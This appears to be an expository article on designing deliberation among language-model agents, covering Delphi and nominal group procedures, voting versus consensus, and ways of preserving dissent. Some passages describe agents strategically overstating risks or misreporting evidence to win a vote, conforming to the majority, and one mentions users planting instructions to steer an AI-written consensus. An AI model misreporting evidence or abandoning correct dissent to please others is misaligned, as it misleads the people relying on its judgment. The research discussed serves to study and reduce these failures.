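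The first failure looks easier to fix. A program could collect a list of facts from every agent before any of them states a preference, then give the combined list to all of them. This is a simple form of the structured exchange that human groups use. The second failure resembles the conformity found in ordinary debates, where a lone correct agent often made little difference.

### Does a shared objective solve the problem?

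If all the agents want the same decision on every possible set of evidence, none of them gains by misleading the others, so honest reporting is an equilibrium under any voting rule. A designer can give agents a common objective much more easily than a court can find twelve jurors with the same threshold of doubt. Strategic withholding is therefore probably a less serious problem for a team of agents working for one user than for a jury.

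Agents can be given the same goal and still disagree about how much evidence is enough. Telling every agent to find the right answer doesn't settle how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed danger. If the prompt makes one agent a cautious auditor and another an optimistic planner, some evidence may be enough for the auditor to raise an alarm but not for the planner. The auditor then has the same reason as a juror to overstate a risk. This can also happen between copies of one model, since their prompts can give them different roles, and between agents that represent different people or companies.

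Whatever its stated goal, an agent rewarded for winning the argument or for agreeing with the final verdict has aims that the other agents don't share. Language models respond to such pressures, as Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues found when they gave agents a reason to please a partner. Their experiments examined the positions agents stated, so they don't show how often agents would misreport private evidence to win a vote.

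Agents may gather too little evidence even when they all want the same outcome. *Information Acquisition in Deliberative Democracies* models voters who share a goal, and for whom learning takes effort but sharing does not. Some voters then rely on others to do the work, although the prospect of discussion can also encourage a few to become experts. Deliberation can make the group's decision more or less accurate, depending on the conditions. An agent that cares only about the group's result would consider the effect on everyone, but one trained to keep its own token use low could leave the research to others.

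A common goal also doesn't solve the problem of hidden profiles. The members in the example above agree completely about what would make one option better, yet vote 3–0 for the wrong one. List's theorem on judgment transformation shows that protecting a discussion from manipulation can require preventing members from considering connected claims together. Agents that truly share the same aims can do without that protection and consider all the evidence at once, but they still need a procedure for bringing each agent's private facts into the discussion.

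## Delphi and nominal group procedures

Researchers designed procedures of this kind for people long before language models. The two best known let members exchange views and vote, but control what each member sees and when. In the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, panelists never meet. In the nominal group technique, which the management scholars Andrew Van de Ven and André Delbecq published around 1970, members sit in the same room but write down their ideas and vote alone.

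### How Delphi works

Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, presented Delphi as a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback in between. The usual question asks for a number, such as the year in which a technology will arrive. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, explains how an exercise runs and which faults of committees it should avoid:

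1. Each expert answers alone, and nobody learns who gave which answer. This limits the influence of dominant members. In earlier studies, the people who talked most swayed the group most, whether or not they knew more.
2. The organisers report the median answer and the range that contains the middle half of the answers. A short summary cuts out "noise", the irrelevant and repetitive talk that fills meetings.
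3. The experts revise their answers. Anyone still far from the median has to give reasons, so the group doesn't overlook something that only an outlier knows.
4. The organisers circulate a summary of those reasons and collect counterarguments. The experts then revise again.
5. The median of the final answers becomes the group's answer. Nobody has to agree with it, which reduces the pressure to compromise.

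### How a nominal group works

The full nominal group technique produces a list of ideas and a vote on them:

1. Members silently write down their own ideas. This stops the group from following the first line of thought that somebody voices.
2. Each member in turn reads out one idea, and a facilitator adds it to a shared list, until no ideas are left. Quiet members contribute as much as talkative ones.
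3. The group goes through the list and clarifies what each item means, so that members don't vote on misunderstandings or spend the whole meeting on one item.
4. Members rank the items privately, and the facilitator adds up the results. Private ballots protect members from pressure to conform.

*Documentless Assessments Using Nominal Group Interviews* (2026) discusses private votes that members later have to explain. If everyone turns over a voting card at the same moment, nobody can wait to see which answer is popular. But private voting doesn't remove every influence. Burton (1987) reports in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity* that even very slight negativity can significantly affect nominal grouping.

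For numerical questions, researchers often use a shorter version called estimate-talk-estimate. Members make private estimates, discuss them freely and then make new private estimates.

### Evidence from human groups

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reported experiments in which students estimated facts they were unlikely to know, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. After one round of feedback, the group's median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51 and didn't change on 80.

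Dalkey also concluded that face-to-face discussion usually makes estimates worse, but the RAND results support this only weakly. In one experiment, Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 questions and discussion groups on 7, a difference that could be due to chance. In another, 23 people completed a Delphi round and then talked in groups of two or three. The discussions improved the overall median on 9 questions and worsened it on 8.

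Delphi's improvement may owe little to the feedback. In an experiment that Dalkey described in 1967, 23 people answered twenty questions, received feedback and answered again. Another 11 people answered the questions twice without feedback. Their second answers were as accurate as the feedback group's and converged about as much on all but two questions. Shu's language-model judges also converged when they merely took a second look.

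In a 1999 review, the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of independent estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. It was more accurate than open discussion in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. It had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) excluded two papers that hadn't measured the accuracy of numerical judgments, which left three studies favoring Delphi over discussion and one favoring discussion.

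Graefe and Armstrong then ran their own comparison with 227 students in 44 groups. Each group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000. The average error was 5.6 percentage points for Delphi, 5.9 for nominal groups and 7.2 for open meetings, but these differences were not statistically significant. Delphi did significantly better than the average of its members' first estimates, while nominal groups did not. The students probably had little to tell one another about such questions, so this was a poor test of how well either procedure gets members to share what only they know.

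Nominal groups seem to do best when the task is to collect ideas. In 1974, Van de Ven and Delbecq had groups draw up a job description for dormitory counsellors. Nominal and Delphi groups produced more distinct ideas than groups that talked freely, and members of nominal groups were the most satisfied. Satisfaction matters when people have to accept the result, but designers of agent systems can ignore it.

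### Averages, reasons and manufactured agreement

Critics of Delphi say that it can manufacture consensus, and Dalkey's data partly support them. In the 1968 experiments, a person's distance from the median was a far better predictor of how much they changed their answer than their distance from the truth. Dalkey called this the "pull of the median" and concluded that the groups had converged too much, because accuracy had improved less than the narrower range of answers suggested.

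The blog post *the delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), which summarises research on Delphi, mentions a study that measured agreement after the exercise had ended. Agreement had barely increased, which suggests that the panelists had adjusted their answers to fit the group without changing their minds. Measures of consensus can't detect this kind of conformity. In the simulations in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi* (Birko, Dove and Özdemir, 2015), the panelists' readiness to conform strongly affected most of the nine measures, while the number of questions had little effect.

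Reasons seem to affect panelists differently from averages. Rowe and Wright found in 1996 that people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. Bolger and Wright (2011) argue in *Improving the Delphi process* that detailed reasoning gives panelists the best clues to the correct answer. Passing on reasons did not improve accuracy in Dalkey's experiments, but those reasons concerned almanac questions, on which few students would have had a good argument.

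Showing people more of other people's reasons doesn't necessarily help either. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, asked 252 people to make ten yes-or-no forecasts. After each forecast, participants saw between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, two-thirds of which always contradicted their own answer. People changed their minds least often in simulated groups of ten, and more often in smaller and larger ones. Group size had no effect on how much their accuracy improved.

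### Which safeguards work for agents

A program can easily make answers anonymous by removing names, roles and model identities and shuffling the answers, which prevents agents from favouring a colleague because of a label. But agents can still count how many others hold each view. Shu's judges saw anonymous verdicts in random order and still became almost unanimous after one round, mostly without needing any reasons.

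A Delphi protocol for agents should therefore separate reasons from numbers:

1. Each agent privately gives an estimate, a range and its reasons, including any fact that the others may not have.
2. A moderator removes names and merges duplicate reasons, but keeps every distinct one.
3. The agents read the reasons and revise before they see any statistics.
4. The moderator reports the median and the middle half of the new answers, and asks the agents outside that range to respond to the main objection.
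5. After a fixed number of rounds, the agents answer privately, and a program takes the median. It also saves the first-round answers.

To run a nominal group, a program can ask each agent for a list of options, take one item from each list in turn and drop duplicates. The agents then ask and answer questions about the items without stating a preference. The program shows each agent all the items in a different random order, and each agent ranks them privately.

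Some of the original reasons for these steps don't apply to AI agents. Agents don't get tired or shy, and nearly all of them contribute when asked. But the shared list is still useful because a fact known to one agent gets the same space on it as a fact known to all. *The Deliberative Illusion* found that debating agents can lose facts as they converge.

Both protocols depend heavily on the moderator, who can drop or distort an argument before anyone else reads it. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) notes that summarising a large panel's comments can introduce bias even when people do it. One moderator prompt in *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026) addresses this by forbidding the model to rank or endorse anything, add new facts, or treat a view as correct because several agents repeat it.

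### One question under different rules

Suppose five agents estimate how many days a company will need to move its records to a new data centre. Their private estimates are 10, 12, 12, 14 and 30, and the right answer is 28. The first four agents base their estimates on the size of the files. Only agent 5 has seen a contract that limits transfers to a few hours each night.

| Procedure | What agent 2 reads before its first revision | If agent 5 now gives in and says 14 |
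|---|---|---|
| Open debate | The file-size argument three times, the contract once, and four estimates | The contract stays in the transcript, but nobody defends it |
| Delphi, with reasons only from outliers | Median 12, middle half 12 to 14 | Nobody hears about the contract |
| Delphi, with reasons from everyone at the start | Each argument once, without estimates | The contract stays in the summary |
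| Nominal group | A list with each consideration once, without estimates | The contract stays on the list |

In this case, the original form of Delphi can do worse than open debate. Agent 5 sees the median before anyone asks for its reasons, and by moving to 14 it enters the middle half and no longer has to explain itself. Showing the median first therefore loses the reasons the procedure was supposed to collect. People may often resist moving toward the median, but language models tend to give way in the first round, so it seems safer to ask for reasons at the start.

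Agent 5's move from 30 to 14 leaves the median at 12 but shrinks the gap between the highest and lowest estimates from 20 days to 4. The panel looks much more certain even though it has no new information. If the panel used the mean, its answer would fall from 15.6 days to 12.4, further from the truth. If three of the other agents instead read about the contract and raise their estimates to 28, the median rises to 28 even if agent 5 gives in.

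### Delphi panels of language models

Early systems kept only parts of the Delphi procedure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used a panel of 50 simulated experts with 40 different roles, but all ran on GPT-4o-mini. In *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025), only the average answers shaped the follow-up questions. Human studies often follow up on the most disputed answers, so this design left out the part of Delphi that takes outlying views into account.

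Lorenz and Fritz (2026) carried out the most thorough test in *Scalable Delphi*. Five agents with different expert personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, gave estimates and reasons. A mediator model summarised these without names, and the agents revised their estimates. In one experiment, panels predicted how often various AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. Panels running on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 percentage points on average, and their predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. But the panels gave only one round of estimates in this experiment, so it did not test whether Delphi's feedback helps.

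Lorenz and Fritz did use two rounds when they repeated studies of human experts. In one of these studies, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from a human panel's by 5.0 points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. The questions have no known answers, so the estimates can only be checked against those of experts.

In another of these studies, they measured how much the agents disagreed:

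| | First round | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Personas thus created little disagreement, and most of it disappeared after a single summary. The gap between models remained, but each panel used only one model and never received the other panel's summary. A mixed panel might have converged too. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and the differences between models, since feedback narrows the final spread.

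They also found that in one case the agents agreed with one another but answered a different question from the human experts. The briefing on a ransomware attack said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The researchers wanted estimates of the amount paid by victims who pay, but four of the five agents on each panel started from the average over all victims, $165,000. Feedback couldn't correct a misreading that most of the panel shared, but the written reasons revealed it. When the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

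### Private votes in model groups

*MDTeamGPT* (2025), a system for simulated medical consultations, draws on the nominal group technique, but there is little evidence about the technique's individual steps. The best evidence concerns the private vote. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared several ways for three AI judges to reach a decision after a debate. Judges who had to reach a consensus were less accurate than judges who voted separately, a statistically significant difference. But the accuracy of separate voting rose only from 50.5% to 53.8% over the debate, which could easily be chance. The result therefore favours keeping the final votes separate, but it doesn't show that the discussion before them was useful.

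### Controlling who reads whom

Delphi gives every panelist the same summary, but a procedure can also vary which agents read one another's contributions. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a program forms random subgroups in every round, and agents see only the contributions from their own subgroup. An idea can then develop in one subgroup before everyone has read the most popular alternative.

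In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a program called DEAR to make these choices. After each round, DEAR scores how similar each pair of agents' conclusions and reasoning are, from 0 to 1. For each agent, it divides that agent's scores by their total plus the number of agents, then subtracts the results from 1 to get the agent's uncertainty. With three agents, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.9/4.5 = 0.20 and 0.6/4.5 = 0.13, leaving an uncertainty of 0.67. A small neural network then selects which other agents' answers each agent will read next, and another adjusts how random the agent's writing is. Both networks learn from whether the final answer is right, while the language models don't change.

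These are the average results for Qwen3-8B, a small model, on four sets of mathematics problems and four sets of other questions:

| | Mathematics | Tokens per problem | Other questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority vote | 65.2% | 4,500 | 68.2% | 3,000 |
| Vote among 16 answers | 66.6% | 23,700 | 66.9% | 11,900 |
| Debate in which everyone reads everyone | 65.3% | 33,500 | 65.5% | 24,300 |
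| DEAR | 72.3% | 10,900 | 73.7% | 7,600 |

DEAR beat even the vote among 16 answers while using fewer tokens, which few forms of debate have done. With stronger models, it also beat ordinary debate, scoring 62.6% to 49.3% on mathematics with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Wu, Song and colleagues report no voting results for those models. Accuracy fell when every agent read all the other agents or none of them, which supports the idea that agents benefit from reading only some of the others.

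It is less clear what the program learned. A lone dissenter gets a high uncertainty score whether it is right or wrong, because the scores measure only how similar the answers are. The program can also tell the agents apart, and the agents had different personas, so it may have learned to rely on certain agents. That would be the opposite of anonymity, though sensible if some agents are more reliable. Training also needs questions with known answers, so the method can't easily learn which agents to connect in a debate about values.

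### Coherent estimates and rankings

On a single numerical question, Black's median result protects Delphi from cycles, provided each panelist prefers answers closer to their own estimate.

This protection doesn't extend to connected estimates, whose medians can contradict one another, as in Dietrich and List's GDP example. Delphi panels that fill in a large risk model face the same problem. Lorenz and Fritz let agents remember their earlier answers, which can help each agent stay consistent, but the medians can still conflict. A safer approach is to take medians only for the inputs and calculate everything else from them, although the result may differ from what most panelists believe.

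A nominal group's final rankings can contain a cycle that doesn't show up when the ranks are added, so a program should have every agent rank every item and should check the ballots for cycles before it announces a result. If the agents also ranked the items before the clarification stage, researchers could compare S before and after that stage.

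## Consensus or recorded dissent as the aim

Whoever designs a discussion must also decide what the group should hand over at the end. In the data-centre example, only one of the five agents has seen the contract that limits transfers. The panel could report its result in four ways:

| Output | What the company reads |
|---|---|
| One agreed answer | The move will take 12 days. |
| Majority answer with recorded dissent | The move will take about 12 days. One agent says 30, because a contract limits transfers to a few hours each night. |
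| Structured disagreement | The time depends on whether the contract applies: about 12 days if not, about 30 if so. |
| Refusal to decide | The estimates are too far apart to use. Someone should check the contract. |

The agreed answer is the easiest to use, but it leaves out the contract.

### Legitimacy and its critics

Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, describes social choice theory as a view of politics in which the decisive act is a secret vote and the goal is the best compromise between fixed, opposed interests. The contrasting ideal is a public forum, where reasoning can change what people want and bring them to agree. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, trace the appeal of consensus to Rousseau's idea that people who agree to a decision remain free even though it binds them. The philosopher Joshua Cohen judged a decision's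 legitimacy by whether free and equal people could agree to it.

This argument applies to AI agents only if they represent people. If five copies of a model agree, no person has consented to anything. The practical argument applies more widely, because a program that must approve or reject a payment needs a single decision.

Defenders of pluralism reply that disagreement is useful. John Stuart Mill thought people learn the basis of their own views only by meeting opposition, and Karl Popper thought policies improve when critics attack them from several directions. The political theorist Iris Marion Young warned that appeals to the common good often favour the powerful. *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* defends bargaining and voting as legitimate where interests really conflict. Requiring agreement also creates a formal problem, because under List's other conditions a discussion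 that always ends in consensus makes one fixed person a dictator.

### When a correct minority can grow

Dissent also helps groups find errors, provided that agents voice it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model this with three rates:

- c is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
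- a is how often an agent that does this also adopts the answer privately.
- γ is how much more often seeing dissent turns a wrong answer right than a right answer wrong.

When almost everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents that privately hold the right answer by

1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

The correct minority therefore grows only if c is below γ / (γ + a), which is about 0.55 when a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6. With these values, the minority grows by 16% each round if agents withhold dissent 40% of the time, but shrinks by 17% each round and dies out if they withhold it 70% of the time.

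Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models on hidden-profile tasks. The further withholding exceeded the limit, the less discussion improved on the initial vote. Telling agents to answer honestly increased the gain. In a follow-up with four models, forcing agents always to withhold nearly removed the gain, but forcing them always to speak up helped only GPT-4o-mini. The other three already gave the same answers in public and in private. Speaking up isn't enough if agents then adopt the majority's answer, which models did more often with step-by-step reasoning switched on. If a group shares a misconception, γ may be zero or negative, in which case a correct minority will not prevail even if its members speak candidly.

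### Agreement on what counts as reasonable

Dryzek and Niemeyer try to reconcile the two ideals by accepting disagreement about answers and seeking agreement at a higher level, which they call meta-consensus:

| | Ordinary consensus | Meta-consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Which values should come first | Which values are legitimate |
| Beliefs | What a policy would do | Which beliefs are credible and relevant |
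| Preferences | Which option to choose | Which options are acceptable, and how to structure the choice |

Agreement on a single dimension, the meta-agreement that List describes, is one way of structuring the choice.

Their main example is a road through protected rainforest in northern Australia. One group put the local community first and wanted to keep the road because they thought it helped the community. Another put the environment first and wanted to close the road because they thought it harmed the environment. A third group also put the environment first but wanted to keep the road, because they thought it would help by attracting tourists and raising concern for the forest. The third group therefore agreed with the first about the road, even though it shared the second group's values.

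A citizens' jury of twelve considered five options. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors, but by the end seven wanted to close the road. The jurors had come to see the choice as between closing the road and leaving it open in some form. Majority voting can't produce a cycle when a group has reduced its options to two, so the vote can be coherent even if members don't agree on how to order the original options along a line. But the jurors also moved towards one answer, so the case is poor evidence that deliberation can structure preferences without producing agreement.

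A better example is a dialogue about HIV policy in Colorado that brought together 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. Neither side changed its values, but they made progress once both accepted that prevention methods had to suit communities with different moral views. They then recommended both moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men, although each side still objected to one of these.

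Dryzek and Niemeyer acknowledge that meta-consensus can be harmful. Campaigners against racial discrimination might have weakened their cause by accepting racist values as legitimate. Leaders can also manufacture a shared dimension. Before Australia's republic referendum, monarchists and supporters of a directly elected president joined in attacking the alternative as a "politicians' republic". Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that this campaign, rather than earlier public discussion, may explain why preferences were so structured before the Deliberative Poll.

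A program could ask agents which values, beliefs and options they consider reasonable before asking what they prefer, but language models might accept everything. When agents in *Voting or Consensus?* could approve as many solutions as they liked, they approved so many that 59% of debates on one exam ended without a decision.

### Voting rules and consensus rules

That study compared four voting rules with three consensus rules, which required a majority, two-thirds or all of the agents to agree. Groups of three agents used either the small or the large version of Llama 3. These are the average scores, leaving out approval voting:

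| Task | Small: voting | Small: consensus | Large: voting | Large: consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad exam (MMLU) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| Harder exam (MMLU-Pro) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| Graduate science | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| Multi-step questions | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| Murder mysteries | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

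The researchers recommend voting for reasoning tasks and consensus for knowledge tasks, but the larger model's results give this advice little support. The small model's 26-point gap on murder mysteries came partly from failures to follow the prompt, and it disappeared with the larger model. Only the gap on reading comprehension remained. On that task, the small model's consensus groups did better on unanswerable questions and worse on answerable ones, so they may have been too ready to call a question unanswerable. The comparison also confounds the decision rule with discussion length, since consensus groups stopped after 1.4 rounds on average and voting groups after 3.4.

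*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern on yes-or-no questions about Japanese law. Consensus beat voting by 3 to 4 percentage points for two models with at least 30 billion parameters, while voting won by 2 to 4 points for two models with 8 billion. The test had only 264 questions, so a gap of 4 points is about ten answers. The choice between voting and consensus therefore seems to matter less for accuracy than the headline results suggest, so designers can choose for other reasons, such as how much dissent they want to keep.

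### When to reverse the majority

A system that records dissent can also act on it. He et al. trained a program called Minority Sentinel to decide when a lone agent should overrule two others. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether it added new arguments and how often each side endorsed the other's reasoning. GPT-4o supplies eight of these by rating argument quality. A small statistical model then estimates the chance that the minority is right, and the program reverses the vote only if that chance is above a threshold.

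The program made 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones on the 686 split votes, so 81.2% of its reversals were correct. When GPT-4o read the whole debate and decided for itself, it made 70 correct reversals and 94 wrong ones (42.7% correct). It restored more correct minority answers than the program did, but its wrong reversals outnumbered its correct ones. He and colleagues think GPT-4o shared the debaters' blind spots.

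The trained program is cautious, so it sided with only 22.3% of the correct minorities and raised overall accuracy by 1.71 percentage points. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each set of questions using the same results they report. With one threshold for all the questions, the gain was 1.08 points. All 11 reversals on school mathematics were correct, compared with 3 of 5 on commonsense questions, so the program may work best where an arithmetic slip is easy to point out. The program also can't help unless some agents disagree with the majority, and debate often removes that dissent after one round.

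### Acting only when one answer is left

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, deal with groups that agree on a wrong answer. Their method, Conformal Social Choice, lets a system refuse to act even when its agents are unanimous. Three different models debate a multiple-choice question and give a probability for every option. The method then works as follows:

1. A program averages the agents' probabilities for each option.
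2. It does the same for n practice questions with known answers, and scores each as 1 minus the average probability of the right answer.
3. It puts these scores in order from smallest to largest and finds the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the share of misses the designer will tolerate, and q is the score in that position.
4. On a new question, it keeps every option with an average probability of at least 1 − q.
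5. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it passes them to a person, and if none remain, it asks for a full review.

With 99 practice questions and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest score. If the new question comes from the same pool, its score is equally likely to take any place when all 100 scores are ranked. So there is at least a 95% chance that its score is no larger than q, and therefore that the right answer is among the options kept. This coverage guarantee holds however badly the agents judge their own confidence.

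The 95% guarantee is an average over all questions, so a single remaining option may be right less often than that. The misses could all fall on questions where one option remains. If those are half of all questions, a system that acts only on those could be wrong a tenth of the time when it acts, without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only a round that the designer picks in advance, not a system that stops as soon as one option remains.

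On 4,158 exam questions, the agents finished in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer 586 times and on the right answer 3,434 times. The method held back 81.9% of the wrong unanimous answers and 31.9% of the right ones. About 4% of the unanimous answers it let through were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers.

Results differed by subject. In law, an option needed an average probability of only 0.3% to stay, and almost seven of the ten options usually did. The method held back 97.5% of wrong consensus but also 95.9% of correct consensus, so it barely distinguished between them. When it could stop at the first round with one option left, it acted on 6.2% of law questions. In mathematics, it held back almost nothing and let through 31 of the 35 wrong answers.

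A much simpler rule is to act only if the top option has an average probability of at least 95%. This rule held back 79.4% of wrong consensus decisions and 26.8% of correct ones. The more complex method is therefore worth using mainly for its guarantee and for the list of plausible options it gives the reviewer.

Running a task several times and checking whether the answers agree is another way to decide when to refuse. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), three separate runs agreed on 54% to 62% of tasks, and the three models tested were right on 87% to 88% of those. But on 5.5% to 10% of tasks, an agent gave the same wrong answer every time, which no test of agreement can catch.

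### Group statements written by AI

For questions of value, some systems write a statement that people with different views can accept. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind tested on 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains how it works. Participants write their opinions, and a language model drafts candidate statements, for example 32. Another model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the best. Participants then rank and criticise the statements, and the system revises the winner.

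*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The revised statements included minority criticisms, so this form of consensus can keep some dissent. But people can vote only on the drafts they see. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) warns that this gives the model control of the agenda, and proposes building fairness into the drafting. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies the risk that participants will plant instructions in their text to steer the consensus.

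In *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), AI agents take part in deliberation on people's behalf. Each agent interviews its user, writes an opinion, ranks the group statements and can add one of its own. The platform picks the winning statement with the Schulze method, which compares chains of majority victories and so can choose a winner even when majority preferences form a cycle.

Low and colleagues compared ten ways to produce a statement, using opinions from ten deliberations. Two AI judges assessed whether each agent's user would prefer the result to a baseline statement, and how close it came to a usable policy on a scale from 1 to 5:

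| | Preferred to baseline (GPT / Claude judge) | Usable as policy (GPT / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

They conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly specific, since naming a deadline or a responsible body gives people something to reject. This is plausible, but the size of the trade-off depends on the judge. The GPT judge rated the specific statement as far less representative, while the Claude judge's ratings differed little.

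A bigger problem is that a statement that satisfies the agents may reflect the views of the underlying model more than those of the users. Agents that wrote from memory produced opinions that were more alike than those of agents that first interviewed their users about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Users could revise their agents' opinions, but only 8 of 91 did.

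### Disagreement as the result

A system can instead report where its agents disagree and why. In *Preserving Disagreement*, seven agents with assigned values rank three policies without seeing one another's rankings. In an earlier version that showed them one another's criticisms, they switched to whichever option nobody had criticised. But keeping agents apart doesn't guarantee that their disagreement reflects their assigned values. According to a stronger model's check of the reasoning, both sides argued from those values in only about half of the expected conflicts.

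A useful report should also show where the reasoning divides. *DiscoUQ* (2026) scores how far the majority and minority rely on the same evidence, and whether they diverge when framing the question, during the reasoning or only at the conclusion. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) uses such patterns to choose between deciding, inquiring further and escalating. In its test on content moderation, moral conflict among people was most strongly linked to "convergent disagreement", in which agents reason alike but decide differently. This pattern is close to what advocates of meta-agreement hope discussion will produce. *EJAI* (2026), a tool for disputes about data centres, gives two agents the same evidence, sets out their exchange in a table and leaves the judgment to the public.

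### Choosing an output

One agreed answer is enough when something outside the group can check it, such as a test suite or a proof checker. If a question has a right answer that is hard to check, as with many diagnoses, a majority answer with recorded dissent seems the better default, because a reviewer can start from the objection. Questions of value need structured disagreement, followed by a vote if someone must decide.

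Refusal makes sense when mistakes are expensive and a competent person is available. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) suggests deferring to a human whenever the system's confidence is lower than the human's expected accuracy. If 15% of a group's unanimous answers are wrong and a reviewer would catch every error, checking them all pays off only if a review costs less than 15% of what a mistake costs. Refusing also causes delay, which usually favours whatever arrangement is already in place.

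First-round ballots are useful for all four outputs and take little extra work to keep. A debate with a blind round already produces them. If one agent normally drafts an answer for the others to improve, each of the others must write one more answer. In *Voting or Consensus?*, having every agent draft independently raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on multi-step questions.

The larger drawback of recording dissent is that it takes up the reader's attention. In the 2–1 splits that He and colleagues studied, the minority was right in about a quarter of cases, so someone who investigates every dissent will look into about four cases for each error found. The record may also need to omit names when agents represent people who could come under pressure.

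Designers should decide separately whether agents can see their own earlier ballots. In *Silent Dissent*, a small Qwen model switched to the majority's answer on 8% of questions when it could see its previous answer and on 89% when it couldn't. Showing agents their ballots may therefore protect dissent, but it could also make them less likely to correct mistakes.

A ballot should include reasons as well as an answer. *The Deliberative Illusion* recommends keeping a shared record of evidence and explicitly tracking caveats. In the data-centre case, a ballot with only "30 days" on it would look like an outlier, and the company still wouldn't know about the contract.
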